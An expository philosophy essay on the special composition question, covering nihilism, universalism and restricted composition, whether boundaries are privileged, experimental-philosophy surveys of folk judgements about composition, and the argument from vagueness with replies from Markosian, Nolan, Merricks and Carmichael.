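# The special composition question and whether nature has privileged boundaries

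## The question and the possible answers

The special composition question asks under what conditions some things compose a further thing. It belongs to metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what it is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* gives two examples. Iron girders bolted together in the centre of Paris seem to compose the Eiffel Tower, while the Eiffel Tower and the Moon seem to compose nothing. Most people would probably agree about both, but it is harder to name the condition that the girders meet and that the tower and the Moon do not.

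Arguments about parts and wholes go back to the Presocratics, and in the first half of the twentieth century logicians turned the subject, mereology (from the Greek word for "part"), into an exact theory. Peter van Inwagen named the special composition question and made it well known in *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987), though he credits Hestevold with a 1981 formulation.

The special composition question bears on boundaries. Someone who thinks that certain atoms compose a person, but that those atoms and the atoms of her coat together compose nothing, treats the boundary around the person as privileged over the boundary around the person and her coat. A further question is whether any boundary is privileged in nature, or only because people find it useful to treat it that way.

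Van Inwagen puts his question in a practical form. If you had some material objects, no two of which shared a part, what would you have to do "to get the xs to compose something"? "The xs" works like the pronoun "they", letting one speak of many things without assuming that they make up a single thing. Since the xs may be quarks or stars, he asks the reader to imagine being omnipotent. He also rules out answers that use the notions of part and whole, such as "Give them a sum", which would be correct but useless.

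The special composition question is about when composition happens. Van Inwagen distinguishes it from the general composition question, which is about what composition is, and which he thinks is far harder. He illustrates the difference with the rule that a number has a reciprocal if and only if it is not 0. Someone who knows only this rule can identify which numbers have reciprocals, but she needs the formula y = 1/x to know what a reciprocal is. Similarly, if we had a correct answer to the special question, we would know when some bricks compose something, but we might still not know what it is for them to compose this particular wall. The exception is the answer that nothing ever composes anything else. It implies a trivial answer to the general question, that some things compose an object only if each of them *is* that object.

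### Part, overlap, fusion, simple, gunk

Philosophers use "part" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) gives examples including the handle of a mug, the left half of a cake, and the cutlery that is part of the tableware even though the knives and forks are separate. Philosophers also count each thing as part of itself, a convention that simplifies the logic. They use "proper part" for the everyday sense, in which a cat's tail is part of the cat but the cat is not part of itself.

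Two things *overlap* when they share a part. Your left hand and your left thumb overlap because the thumbnail is part of both. Some things *compose* an object, their *fusion* (many authors write "sum"), if each of them is part of it and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. The second condition excludes objects with extra parts. If a necklace consists entirely of pearls, the pearls compose it, since every part of the necklace, even a slice that runs through two neighbouring pearls, overlaps some pearl. If someone adds a clasp, the pearls do not compose the necklace and clasp together, because the clasp overlaps no pearl.

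Korman and Carmichael (2016), in *Composition*, warn newcomers that philosophers use "compose" in different ways. Van Inwagen also requires that the things composing an object not overlap. For him, the pearls compose the necklace and so do the atoms, but the pearls and the atoms together do not. This difference matters little in what follows.

A *simple* is an object with no proper parts. Electrons may be simples, but nothing you could pick up is one. *Gunk* is matter whose every part has proper parts, so it contains no simples. If butter were gunk, you could keep halving it forever and never reach a piece that couldn't be halved. Whether any actual matter is gunk is an open question.

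### Never, always, sometimes

*Mereological nihilism* is the view that things never compose anything, so only simples exist. According to the nihilist, there are simples arranged statuewise but no statue. *Universalism* is the view that any things whatever compose something. To take Korman and Carmichael's example, your nose and the Eiffel Tower have a fusion, an object with one part made of flesh on your face and another made of iron in Paris. Universalism implies that the atoms where your nose is have a fusion, but it doesn't settle what kinds of object there are, so it leaves open whether that fusion is a nose.

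*Restricted composition* is the view that some collections compose something and others do not. It fits first impressions best, but it needs a condition for when composition occurs, and the obvious conditions do badly. Van Inwagen tried four kinds of physical bond, each tighter than the one before. If things compose something whenever they touch, then two people who shake hands create a new object and destroy it when they let go. If the things must be fastened, so that few ways of pushing or pulling would separate them, the two people still create a new object when their fingers become paralysed mid-handshake. If the things must be stuck together, they create one when their palms are glued. Even if the things must be joined so closely that nobody could find the boundary between them, a surgeon could create a new object by cutting a hand off each of two identical twins and joining the stumps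 that neatly.

Van Inwagen finds no new object in any of these cases. He concedes that he cannot derive this verdict from anything more plausible than the verdict itself, and it will not persuade a reader who does see a third thing in the handshake. He concludes only that a bond cannot be the *complete* explanation of why a new thing exists. He allows that some things may begin to compose something at the moment they become bonded, and bricks in a wall are a natural candidate.

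On Carmichael's proposal, the bricks in a wall compose something, but two people shaking hands do not. Lump-like things such as bricks can compose something by being stuck together, whereas things that depend on an ongoing process, such as organisms, compose something only if their activities add up to an event that unifies them. Korman and Carmichael admit that this still leaves out some scattered objects that common sense seems to recognise. Van Inwagen settled on organicism, the view that things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life. Others hold that there is no informative condition for composition and that each case is a brute fact.

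### Counting the objects

The views differ over how many things there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) gives the example of a hammer head and a handle. If they compose something, there are three things: the head, the handle and the hammer. If they do not, there are two.

Suppose that nothing material exists except n simples and whatever they compose. The nihilist counts n objects. The universalist holds that every selection of one or more simples has a fusion (a single simple is its own fusion). Each simple is either in or out of a selection, so there are 2^n selections, or 2^n − 1 excluding the empty one. Different selections cannot share a fusion, because a simple that belongs to only one of them would have to overlap some simple in the other, and distinct simples never overlap. With ten simples, the nihilist therefore counts 10 objects and the universalist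 counts 1,023, of which 1,013 are composites.

The formula depends on two assumptions that are not part of universalism. The first is that everything consists of simples. Gunk has no simples to count, and any gunky object has infinitely many parts. The second is that the same things never compose two objects at once. Someone who thinks that a statue and its clay are two objects with the same atoms will reject this and get a larger total. If both assumptions hold, the possible totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A universe with exactly two material objects would then be impossible, which some philosophers find hard to believe.

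A restricted view gives a number between the nihilist's and the universalist's, and that number depends on how the simples are arranged. Suppose contact were the right condition and ten partless blocks stood in a row, each touching only its neighbours. Every unbroken stretch of the row would then be an object, giving ten single blocks, nine pairs, eight triples, and so on up to the whole row, for a total of 55. If the blocks were scattered, the total would drop to 10, while the nihilist's and universalist's numbers would stay the same. Van Inwagen's illustration has six blocks in two separate groups, where contact yields seven clumps. If the blocks have no parts, there are 6 objects on the nihilist's view, 13 on the contact view and 63 on the universalist's.

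### Three questions about one boundary

A boundary is any way of dividing some matter into an inside and an outside. Discussions of composition often treat three questions about a boundary as one. The first is whether an object exists that consists of exactly the matter inside. The second is whether the boundary is *privileged*, meaning that some fact distinguishes it from the other ways of dividing the same matter. The third is whether the boundary is sharp, so that every particle is definitely inside or definitely outside.

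Sharpness is the easiest to separate from the rest. Wyoming's border is as sharp as surveyors can make it, although it corresponds to no physical discontinuity in the ground. The edge of a mountain is blurry, even though people did not create the mountain. Both examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries. Living things also have blurry edges. A whisker coming loose from a cat is, for a while, neither clearly part of the cat nor clearly not.

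A privileged boundary is *objective* if it is privileged independently of anyone's interests, concepts or agreements, and *conventional* if it is privileged because of them. Wyoming's border is conventional, but it is still real and not a matter of opinion. Different laws apply on either side of it, and anyone who thinks Denver is in Wyoming is wrong.

*Drawing Boundaries* (Smith 2019) makes a related distinction between "fiat" boundaries, which come from human demarcation, and "bona fide" boundaries, which are real physical discontinuities. This is close to the distinction between conventional and objective boundaries, but it does not identify which boundary is privileged. A human body is full of physical discontinuities that exist whatever anyone thinks, from the lining of the stomach to the membrane of each cell. In *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, Smith and Varzi (1997) take the boundary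 of a man called John to be the surface of his skin, then immediately ask about inner boundaries. Anyone who holds that the skin is objectively privileged as the boundary of a person needs to explain why that discontinuity counts and the others do not.

An account of which composite objects exist need not explain why some boundaries are privileged. If universalism is true, every boundary has an object inside it, so any privilege must come from some other fact. If nihilism is true, no boundary contains a composite object, but the simples inside one may still hold together far more tightly than they hold to anything outside, and that fact could privilege the boundary. Restricted composition comes closest to connecting the two questions, because an object may exist inside one boundary and not inside a rival, which is itself a difference between them. But the condition for composition may be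 met inside the rival boundaries too. If contact is sufficient, for example, a row of touching blocks contains many overlapping objects. The condition may also depend on us. Kriegel, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, treats composition as a secondary quality, the status that many philosophers give to colour. A boundary privileged by composition of that sort would not be objective in the sense defined here.

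The dispute about existence may be only verbal. In a teaching handout, *The Special Composition Question* (2002), Dorr describes the possibility that nihilists and universalists mean different things by "there is", and that each side speaks truly in its own language. Even if this were right, the question of whether nature has privileged boundaries would remain, because how people use "there is" has no effect on how tightly particles hold together.

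Suppose Ana has a pacemaker in her chest and bacteria in her gut, and is holding a phone. If her own living tissue is always included, and the pacemaker, the bacteria and the phone can each be included or left out, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate boundaries. The universalist accepts an object inside each of the eight, and the nihilist inside none. Contact is a restricted condition, but it also allows all eight, since the pacemaker, the bacteria and the phone all touch her. None of these three answers favors one candidate over another. Most people would probably leave out the phone and hesitate over the pacemaker, and it is not obvious whether they would be tracking a fact about Ana or a habit of classification.

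Some AI-safety researchers propose rules that would require AI systems to respect the boundaries of persons, so people in that field have asked whether such boundaries are objective or conventional.

None of the eight candidates for Ana has a perfectly sharp boundary. An oxygen molecule passing through the wall of her lung is briefly a borderline case for all of them.

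## What surveys of ordinary judgement show

The remark that most people would leave the phone out of Ana is a guess about ordinary judgement. Philosophers who write about composition often rely on such guesses, because ordinary judgement seems to count against both extreme views. Nihilism implies that there are no tables, and universalism implies that there are trout-turkeys, objects made of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, even if the two halves are miles apart.

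The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting objection the argument from counterexamples. The objection is that universalism implies that there are trout-turkeys, but there are none, so universalism is false. A parallel argument against nihilism uses tables as the counterexample. Some universalists reply that ordinary speakers never meant to deny that trout-turkeys exist, because they were tacitly talking only about ordinary things. Other philosophers concede that their view conflicts with ordinary belief but argue, for example, that people are not firmly committed to the belief, or that it is nearly as good as true.

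These replies depend on what people think, and philosophers disagree about that. Eli Hirsch thinks it is "crazy" to say in plain English that something is composed of his nose and the Eiffel Tower. Amie Thomasson thinks ordinary people have no view about such objects, and would accept that they exist if someone explained a word for them. Rose and Schaffer (2017) tried to settle this with experiments in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*.

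### Rose and Schaffer's experiments

Rose and Schaffer wrote short stories about particular cases because they expected that asking people the special composition question directly would produce blank incomprehension or noise. They recruited readers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first story, Sally and Tom, the leaders of rival political factions, seal a deal with a public handshake. One onlooker, Andy, says that contact is not enough to create a new thing. Another, Liz, says that Sally and Tom created a new, larger thing made of them both. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant "Andy is right", 4 meant "Neither is right" and 7 meant "Liz is right". A second group read a version in which the handshake also served as the model for a sculpture. The average answer was 2.48 in the first group and 4.86 in the second.

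The other stories followed the same plan. A researcher glues together two "gollywags", an invented kind of object, and in one version he sits on them and his back stops hurting. Another researcher glues two mice together, and in one version the pair detects explosives faster and more accurately than a dog. In the last story, an avalanche scatters rocks across a man's lawn. In some versions he gives them no use. In others he decides that they make the lawn beautiful where they lie (an "accorded" function), or he rearranges them the next day to make it beautiful (a "designed" function). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the rocks "actually compose something".

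| Story | Participants | Average with no function | Average with a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 55 | 2.48 | 4.86 |
| Gollywags | 115 | 3.85 | 5.15 |
| Mice | 204 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Rocks on a lawn | 169 | 3.05 | 5.05 (accorded), 5.84 (designed) |

These numbers exclude 25 people who failed comprehension questions. The gollywag averages combine glued pairs with pairs that merely touched, and the mouse averages include versions with an invented animal in place of the mice.

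Rose and Schaffer found no sign that glue made a difference compared with mere contact. This is surprising if, as several philosophers had supposed, ordinary people think that things compose something when they are firmly attached. They also detected no effect of whether the animals were familiar or whether the glued pair had a name. Rose and Schaffer acknowledge that failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

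Success did seem to matter. In another story, a man ties two ropes together to drag away an old water heater. When the heater moved, 63% of participants said he had made a single, unified object, compared with 36% when it stayed put. The study had 68 participants.

Rose and Schaffer also tested Thomasson's prediction. They rewrote the handshake story so that Andy defends universalism, saying that a "Sally-Tom hybrid" existed before the handshake and will exist after it, even though nobody usually talks about it. Liz replies that there is no such thing. Rose and Schaffer report that the 29 participants strongly agreed with Liz, with an average rating of 1.88. But they say they used the same scale as in the first handshake story, where a low number meant agreement with Andy. They may have reversed the labels, but as described, the rating doesn't support their reading.

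The wording limits what some of the other results can show. A universalist would also say that the handshake created nothing new, since she thinks Sally and Tom already had a fusion before it, so a low score in the first handshake study does not count against universalism. The question about the rocks avoids this problem. Every story also presupposes that its people, mice, ropes or rocks exist, and participants were asked only whether these make up something further. They never had to say whether some atoms compose a mouse, which the nihilist denies.

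Rose and Schaffer attribute their results to a general human tendency to see purposes in things, which psychologists call teleological thinking. Young children say that lions are for going to the zoo and that clouds are for raining. Adults usually know better, but the tendency returns under time pressure, even among professional physical scientists. Rose and Schaffer think that people project intentions onto nature as a whole, and count several things as one partly because they think the things serve a purpose together. If we learned that people call something alive when they think it has a spirit, we would ignore their opinions in biology. Similarly, Rose and Schaffer conclude, intuitions about composition should carry no weight in metaphysics.

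They suspect that this conclusion helps universalism and nihilism somewhat, because both are simple views that people often reject as counterintuitive. It doesn't help to choose between them, because each view can blame the same error for the judgements that conflict with it. A universalist can say that people deny composition only because they see no purpose, and a nihilist can say that people affirm it only because they do see one.

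### Korman and Carmichael's replies

Korman and Carmichael (2017), in *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, argue that the experiments don't show that purposes influence intuitions about composition. They point out that in the stories with a function, unlike the others, someone also intends there to be a thing of a particular kind, such as a bomb detector or a rock garden. People can have such intentions without having a purpose in mind. A child might stack her stuffed animals to make an "animal pyramid" and insist that it isn't *for* anything. If participants were responding to these intentions, they may not have been mistaken, since some philosophers believe that a maker's intentions help determine which artifacts exist. Others, including van Inwagen, deny this. Even if these intentions do help determine which artifacts exist, the boundaries of artifacts would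 then depend on what people intend, and the view would not extend to persons, whom nobody makes in that way.

Korman and Carmichael also doubt that the answers express intuitions, meaning immediate judgements that don't come from conscious reasoning. Of the 28 people who read the story about the sculptor, 15 answered 3, 4 or 5, and only ten answered 6 or 7. Of the 56 who read about rocks with no function, 22 gave answers in the middle of the scale. One would not expect this if most participants simply saw that composition occurs or that it doesn't. The midpoint was also labelled "Neither is right", but either Sally and Tom created a new object or they did not, so it is hard to know what someone who chose that answer believed about the handshake. Other participants may have sided with Liz because she gave a better reason than Andy, even though their first reaction was that the politicians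 compose nothing.

Participants may also have pictured very different things. Two gollywags that support a sore back must be roughly seat-like, whereas two gollywags that aren't described any further could be alien creatures stuck together at the tips of their antennae. Some of the wording was also leading. The story about the sculptor describes the politicians as providing "a model", and one of the gollywag stories mentions "the Gollywag-Supporter" as if it were already settled that there is one thing. Korman and Carmichael recommend neutral wording, pictures, and a test with artifacts that have no purpose, like the animal pyramid.

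Even if purposes influence people's intuitions, Korman and Carmichael see no reason to dismiss those intuitions, because the purposes in these stories are real. It is not unscientific to think that an umbrella is for blocking the rain, and a child's mistake about clouds does not show that an adult is mistaken about a back support. This answers the charge of superstition, but a purpose can be real and still have nothing to do with composition. Korman and Carmichael think that purpose is neither sufficient nor necessary for composition. They borrow an example from Hestevold, in which a radio at Cape Kennedy and a radio in an orbiting capsule together serve the purpose of communication but seem to compose nothing. The atoms in a pebble usually serve no purpose together, yet they seem to compose a pebble. If an irrelevant factor moves people's judgements by two points on a seven-point scale,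 that seems a reason to trust those judgements less, whether or not superstition is involved.

Korman and Carmichael also say that philosophers can rely on their own intuitions. They report that, unlike the survey respondents, they judge that the politicians compose nothing even when posing for a sculptor. Rose and Schaffer had objected that metaphysicians disagree with each other as much as anyone. Korman and Carmichael answer that nihilists and universalists usually admit that their views sound odd, which suggests that they have the same intuitions and were argued out of them. This answer is plausible, but the claim that Korman and Carmichael are themselves resistant to the influence of purposes rests on their own reports, and both had already defended ordinary objects in print.

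### Evidence from judgements about persistence

In *Cognitive Science for the Revisionary Metaphysician*, Rose replies to the creative-intentions account with a study of persistence, the question of when an object survives a change. A hiker named John finds a glowing rock that houses microorganisms and smashes it into three pieces. Participants thought the rock had survived when the microorganisms could then reach new minerals and the glow returned, but thought it had not when the glow faded to black. Rose argues that John's intentions were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference, but concedes that nobody measured what participants took those intentions to be. When Rose reran the study, he also asked about the belief that nature is driven to preserve living things, and a causal-modelling procedure indicated that this belief produced the judgements about the rock.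 This result supports the charge of superstition more directly than the experiments on composition do.

Rose, in *Mentalizing Objects*, adds cases in which no agent organises the parts. People were more likely to say that a cloud forest survived having much of its water replaced by sulphur dioxide if it still maintained the local habitat. He reports a similar pattern for a cave damaged by an earthquake and for a protein that loses molecules. If creative intentions must belong to an actual agent, as Rose takes Korman and Carmichael to mean, such intentions can't explain these results.

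In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity* (2025), Zeng and Rips asked students about objects that split in two. In one story, a man leaves his pole-jumping tube in his yard overnight and finds two shorter tubes in the morning, only one of which still works. The 58 students in the first experiment rated how likely each piece was to be the original, and keeping the function raised the rating by about one point on a five-point scale. Function mattered again in a second experiment, with 30 students after exclusions. Zeng and Rips showed drawings of the objects and controlled for similarity of shape, which greatly reduces the worry that people were picturing different things.

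These results make it harder to dismiss the influence of function as an accident of Rose and Schaffer's wording. But they concern whether an object continues to exist, and someone could use function to judge that without using it to judge whether several things compose one. None of the three works reports the test that Korman and Carmichael proposed, in which people judge whether the parts of a purposeless artifact compose something.

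Rose also disputes the claim that participants were giving considered answers instead of intuitions. He cites a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most people make at least one mistake on a short test of such puzzles, which suggests that suppressing an intuition takes effort and that people usually don't bother. This is a reason to doubt that participants talked themselves out of their intuitions, but the answers in the middle of the scale may indicate that they had no intuition to begin with.

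### The debunking argument

A more general argument against ordinary judgement does not depend on purposes at all. Imagine a dog standing by a tree. People see a dog and a tree, but they could have divided the same matter differently. They could have recognised a "trog", a partly furry and partly wooden object composed of the dog and the tree trunk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three premises:

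1. There is no explanatory connection between how we believe the world divides into objects and how it actually does.
2. If there is no such connection, it would be a coincidence if our beliefs about objects were correct.
3. If it would be a coincidence, we shouldn't believe that there are trees.

The case for the first premise is that we believe in trees and not trogs because of our upbringing and an innate tendency to group some features together. That tendency may have helped our ancestors survive, but it would have helped them equally whether or not the matter in a tree composes anything. The argument aims to remove our reason for believing in trees, though it does not show that there are none. If it succeeds, the nihilist has much less to explain away.

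Universalists can reject the second premise. On their view, almost any way of dividing the scene would have picked out real objects, so it is no coincidence that ours does. But this reply accepts the trog as well as the tree, so it does not privilege the tree's boundary. Another reply rejects the first premise by holding that our beliefs determine which objects there are. Our beliefs are then connected to the objects, but the boundaries are conventional.

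For ordinary judgement to be evidence of objective boundaries, our beliefs would have to depend on where those boundaries are. Some philosophers suggest that God arranged for our experiences to be largely accurate, or that we can grasp what composes what by rational insight. *Perceptual metaphysics* (2025) bases its defence on a version of naive realism, which holds that when perception goes well, the experience consists partly in the presentation of the things that make our beliefs about objects true. If seeing a tree is like this, the tree itself helps explain why we believe in it. The defence does not rely merely on experience seeming to present composite objects, which a nihilist can accept.

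The defence works only if perception is accurate in these cases, and a nihilist will say that there is never a tree there to see. It is also less effective against universalism than against nihilism, because someone can see a tree without seeing that there is no trog.

Surveys can show how people divide the world, and with better wording and pictures they could probably show whether purposes or creative intentions have more influence. But survey results can't establish whether the division is correct. Even if every participant had answered 7 about the glued mice, a universalist would still say the mice composed something before anyone glued them, and a nihilist would still deny that the mice existed.

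## The argument from vagueness against restricted composition

Restricted composition comes closest to ordinary judgement, and the best-known argument against it starts from the vagueness of that judgement. People say that things compose something when they stick together and move as one, but they have no exact degree of sticking together in mind. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis argued that a restriction on composition must be vague to fit our intuitions, but that no restriction can be vague. He concluded that composition is unrestricted. Theodore Sider developed the argument in *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001).

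### A hammer put together in small steps

Korman, in *The Argument from Vagueness* (2010), illustrates the argument with someone fitting a hammer head onto a handle. Suppose that the head and the handle have no parts of their own, and that nothing else material exists except whatever they compose. At the start they lie apart and seem to compose nothing. At the end they seem to compose a hammer. Now divide the work into steps so small that each moves the head by a fraction of a nanometre. Philosophers call this a sorites series: neighbouring cases barely differ, but the two ends clearly do. The argument has four premises:

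1. If universalism is false, there can be a sorites series that runs from a case where composition definitely does not occur to a case where it definitely does.
2. Every such series contains either a sharp cut-off, where composition occurs at one step and not at the step before, or borderline cases, where it is vague whether composition occurs.
3. There cannot be borderline cases of composition.
4. There cannot be sharp cut-offs.

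If all four premises are true, universalism follows. But a nihilist will reject the first premise, because she thinks that no series reaches a case of composition. She counts two objects at every step of the assembly and the universalist counts three, so neither has to say when the number changes. So if the argument is otherwise sound, it refutes restricted composition but not universalism or nihilism. Castillo-Gamboa's *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness* presents it as forcing a choice between these two radical views. Sider argues against nihilism separately.

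The case against a sharp cut-off is that nothing seems able to explain it. If the head and handle compose nothing at one step and compose a hammer at the next, the only relevant difference is a fraction of a nanometre, which seems too small to bring an object into existence. Sider finds it hard to accept an unexplained cut-off, which he calls "metaphysically arbitrary". A precise cut-off for the word "bald" would also be arbitrary, but only because we could just as well have used the word for people with one hair more or fewer.

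### Counting without a vague word

The premise that rules out borderline composition is less obvious. Korman remarks that borderline cases of composition seem just as clearly possible as borderline cases of redness. The argument against them involves counting. Consider the sentence "There are exactly two concrete things". In logical notation it reads:

∃x∃y(Cx ∧ Cy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Cz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

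The sentence means that there are two distinct concrete things, x and y, and that anything concrete is either x or y. "Concrete" here is shorthand for "not a number, set, proposition, and so on". Without that restriction, the sentence would be false in every possible situation, because there are infinitely many numbers.

Counting only the head, the handle and anything they compose, the sentence "There are exactly two things" is true before the hammer is assembled and false afterwards, because the hammer is a third thing. If at some stage it is vague whether the head and handle compose anything, then it is indeterminate whether there are two things or three, and the sentence is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

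Lewis and Sider think that vagueness comes from words. In Lewis's example, it is vague where the Australian outback begins because there are many regions with slightly different borders and nobody has decided which of them "the outback" refers to, not because a single region has a blurry border. Philosophers call such candidate meanings *precisifications*. If the counting sentence is vague, some expression in it should have several precisifications. But the sentence contains only "concrete", "and", "if", "or", the identity sign, and the quantifiers "there is" and "anything", none of which seems vague.

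"There is" looks like the best candidate. Suppose it had two precisifications, one that covered the hammer and one that didn't. Then there would be something the second left out. But in this sentence "there is" is meant to cover absolutely everything, so the second would not be a precisification of it.

### A vague edge and vague existence

Borderline composition does not always make the number of things indeterminate. In an example of Korman's, a billion things are definitely parts of Tibbles the cat, and one further thing, which we can call a loose hair, is a borderline part. It is vague whether the billion things compose Tibbles, because it is vague whether she also includes the hair. If they don't compose Tibbles, they plausibly compose nothing, so it is vague whether they compose anything. But leaving aside other composites such as paws, there are exactly a billion and two things whether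 or not the hair is part of Tibbles: the billion parts, the hair and the cat.

The universalist counts more objects, because she thinks the billion things have one fusion and those things plus the hair have another. She then has to say which of these nearly identical objects is the cat, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of the many.

In *Composition and Vagueness*, Merricks (2005) makes the same point about a person who slowly loses an atom, and describes what a case of vague existence would have to be like instead. Suppose that things are parts of the same object if some relation holds between them to at least two degrees, are not if it doesn't hold at all, and are a borderline case if it holds to one degree. In a universe of three simples, each related to the others to one degree, it is vague whether there are three things or four. The half-assembled hammer is like this, because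 there is no definite object that the head and handle might or might not compose.

A vague boundary is therefore not enough for the counting argument to apply, and it does not by itself show that Ana is not an object. The oxygen molecule in the wall of her lung is a borderline part of her, but there is definitely one Ana and one molecule. Likewise, if it is vague whether her pacemaker is part of her, there is still one Ana and one pacemaker.

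Someone could still try to rule out vague edges by claiming that "part" is precise. Lewis thought that the words for overlap, the sharing of parts, are precise. Merricks points out that it is easier to deny that "part" is precise than to deny that "exists" is, which is why the argument relies on counting.

Ana's beginning and end are more difficult. Suppose that some cells compose nothing until they work together as an organism, and that they come to do so gradually. Partway through, it is vague whether Ana exists in addition to the cells. Her end is similar on van Inwagen's organicism, which ties composition to life. A life can end gradually, and while it is ending, it is vague whether a composite object still exists. Someone who thinks that a corpse is the same object that used to be alive can avoid this result by saying that the body definitely exists throughout and that only the words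 "alive" and "person" have borderline cases.

Sider also applied the argument to the question of when objects come into and go out of existence. His answer, in *Against Vague Existence* (Sider 2003), is as permissive as universalism. For any objects at any times, something consists of exactly those objects at exactly those times. One such thing would coincide with Ana from noon until ten past twelve today and exist at no other time. On this view, the only vagueness about Ana's beginning is in which of many objects, each with a precise first moment, we call "Ana". Many opponents would rather reject one of the premises than accept so many short-lived objects.

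### Sharp cut-offs

Markosian (1998), in *Brutal Composition*, accepts that some things compose something and others do not, but denies that any informative, finitely long condition separates them. On his view, facts about composition are brute, meaning that no other facts explain them. A defender of this view can reject the premise that rules out sharp cut-offs, and say that the head and handle begin to compose a hammer at some particular step, though nothing explains why it is that step.

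Although Markosian takes facts about composition to be brute, he allows that two universes alike in every other respect must be alike in what composes what. One might similarly think that goodness depends on other features even if there is no formula for which things are good. His main argument is that every proposed condition for composition fails, so there probably isn't one. He concedes that the view is counterintuitive at first. The view would also be of limited use to someone asking which boundaries are privileged, because it could be an objective fact that Ana's parts compose something and that her parts and her phone together do not, but how those parts hold together would not explain it.

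In *Vagueness, Multiplicity and Parts*, Nolan (2004) defends cut-offs differently. He is a universalist, but he thinks Lewis's argument has a gap, because a precise line can satisfy vague intuitions. Suppose a dictator frees one citizen from taxes each year, and custom requires that the citizen be bald. "Bald" is vague, but if the dictator names a man with no hair at all, his precise choice definitely satisfies the custom. Our intuitions about composition may similarly require only that things compose something if they touch, are hard to separate and act together, and that they compose nothing if they are widely scattered and move independently. A precise line between these extremes would satisfy both conditions.

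This would not work if our intuition were that things compose something *if and only if* they stick together well enough. Any precise line would then conflict with the intuition in the borderline cases. Nolan thinks we could weaken such a principle and keep most of its appeal. He also warns that Lewis's reasoning would prove too much, because almost all of our evidence about what the world is fundamentally like comes in vague language, and we would have to ignore it whenever we thought the truth was precise.

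Nolan answers the charge of arbitrariness by noting that someone can believe in a cut-off without claiming to know where it is. Someone who said that atoms have a fusion only if they are within 1.34 millimetres of each other would have to explain why the cut-off was not 1.36, but someone who says only that there is a cut-off would not. Universalism is no better explained, since nobody has a deeper account of why every collection should compose something. Nolan admits that universalism is simpler, but that is a separate argument from the one about vagueness. His reply preserves our judgements about clear cases, but it gives us no positive reason to believe in a hidden cut-off between them.

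Merricks questions whether the hammer series, in which a head moves gradually towards a handle, shows that a sharp cut-off in composition would be odd. The hormone DHT contributes to baldness, but if you lined men up by their DHT levels, it would not be strange to find a bald man next to one with a full head of hair, because baldness does not depend on DHT alone. A cut-off is strange only if the series varies what the feature depends on. Most defenders of restricted composition don't claim to know what composition depends on, so Sider can't assume that whatever it depends on varies smoothly as the head approaches the handle.

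Merricks then asks the reader to imagine that every composite object whistles, that no simple does, and that the whistling is never borderline and does not result from anything the parts do together. Anyone could then hear exactly when composition began. Merricks thinks that if composition is restricted, something like this story must be true. If a composite were nothing more than its parts, there would be no reason to accept some fusions and deny others. So each composite must have some feature that does not reduce to its parts and their relations. He suggests that this feature could be the power to cause things that the parts, working together, do not cause. Korman notes that consciousness could play a similar role.

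Merricks illustrates this with a thinker, Ana, and all of her atoms except one in her left arm. He says those atoms do not compose a thinker, because otherwise there would be two thinkers in her chair. If Ana then loses the extra atom, the remaining atoms go on causing exactly what they caused before, but now they compose her. Merricks infers that Ana causes more by thinking than her atoms cause. A critic could reply that if the atoms cause the same things whether or not they compose a thinker, it is not obvious that any effect is left for Ana to cause. Merricks's test also gives a reason to deny that hammers exist, because a hammer's atoms together seem able to do whatever the hammer does to a nail.

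His argument that the special feature is never vague relies partly on the claim that existence is never vague. Lewis and Sider accept that claim, so he can fairly use it against them, but it gives no independent reason to think that Ana's existence began at an exact moment.

### A definite object with borderline parts

In the case of Tibbles, the number of things is determinate because there is definitely a cat. Carmichael (2011), in *Vague Composition Without Vague Existence*, suggests that every case of borderline composition is like this, and so denies that borderline composition can make the number of things indeterminate. He imagines simples drifting together until it is vague whether they compose a cloud. On his view, there is then definitely one further object, a "proto-cloud", and it is vague only whether the simples are parts of it. The proto-cloud is located where the simples are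 and can later become a cloud.

This is stranger than the cat example, because Tibbles has a billion definite parts and the proto-cloud has none. Carmichael has to distinguish being inside the region an object occupies from being part of the object. He thinks this is acceptable, and notes that philosophers who believe in simples with a size already make a similar distinction.

Carmichael also needs to say when the proto-cloud begins to exist. If this were vague, existence would again be vague, so he accepts a sharp line. At first the simples definitely compose nothing, it is definite that they definitely compose nothing, and so on without end. The proto-cloud appears at the first stage where that is no longer true. Carmichael argues that anyone who explains vagueness by precisifications is already committed to a sharp line there, and that we have no intuitions about such a remote boundary.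 An object still appears suddenly, but at a point where this may be easier to accept. If he is right, Ana could begin to exist at an exact moment even though it was vague for some time afterwards whether any cell was part of her.

Korman discusses a simpler way to find a definite object. If future things exist, then the half-assembled head and handle are borderline parts of a hammer that definitely exists, but in the future. But if the carpenter gives up halfway, there will never be a hammer. A defender of this reply must then say that composition definitely does not occur at the halfway stage, although the same stage would have been a borderline case if the carpenter had finished.

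### Vague quantifiers

Another reply holds that the counting sentence contains a vague expression. Kathrin Koslicki objected that Sider had given too little support for the claim that quantifiers such as "there is" are precise. Sider agreed that his defence had been thin and offered two further arguments.

He says that we can ordinarily describe the precisifications of a vague word in language that is not itself vague at the relevant point. For "bald", we can describe sets of people by how many hairs they have. For "there is", we would have to say that there is something which one precisification covers and another does not, and whether there is such a thing is what was supposed to be vague. Vague quantifiers may still be possible, but they would be radically unlike familiar vague words.

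Sider's other argument depends on the idea that some meanings are more natural than others, in that they match real divisions in the world. If one available meaning for a word is far more natural than its rivals and fits our usage well enough, the word has that meaning and isn't vague. He thinks that "there is", used without restriction, has such a meaning.

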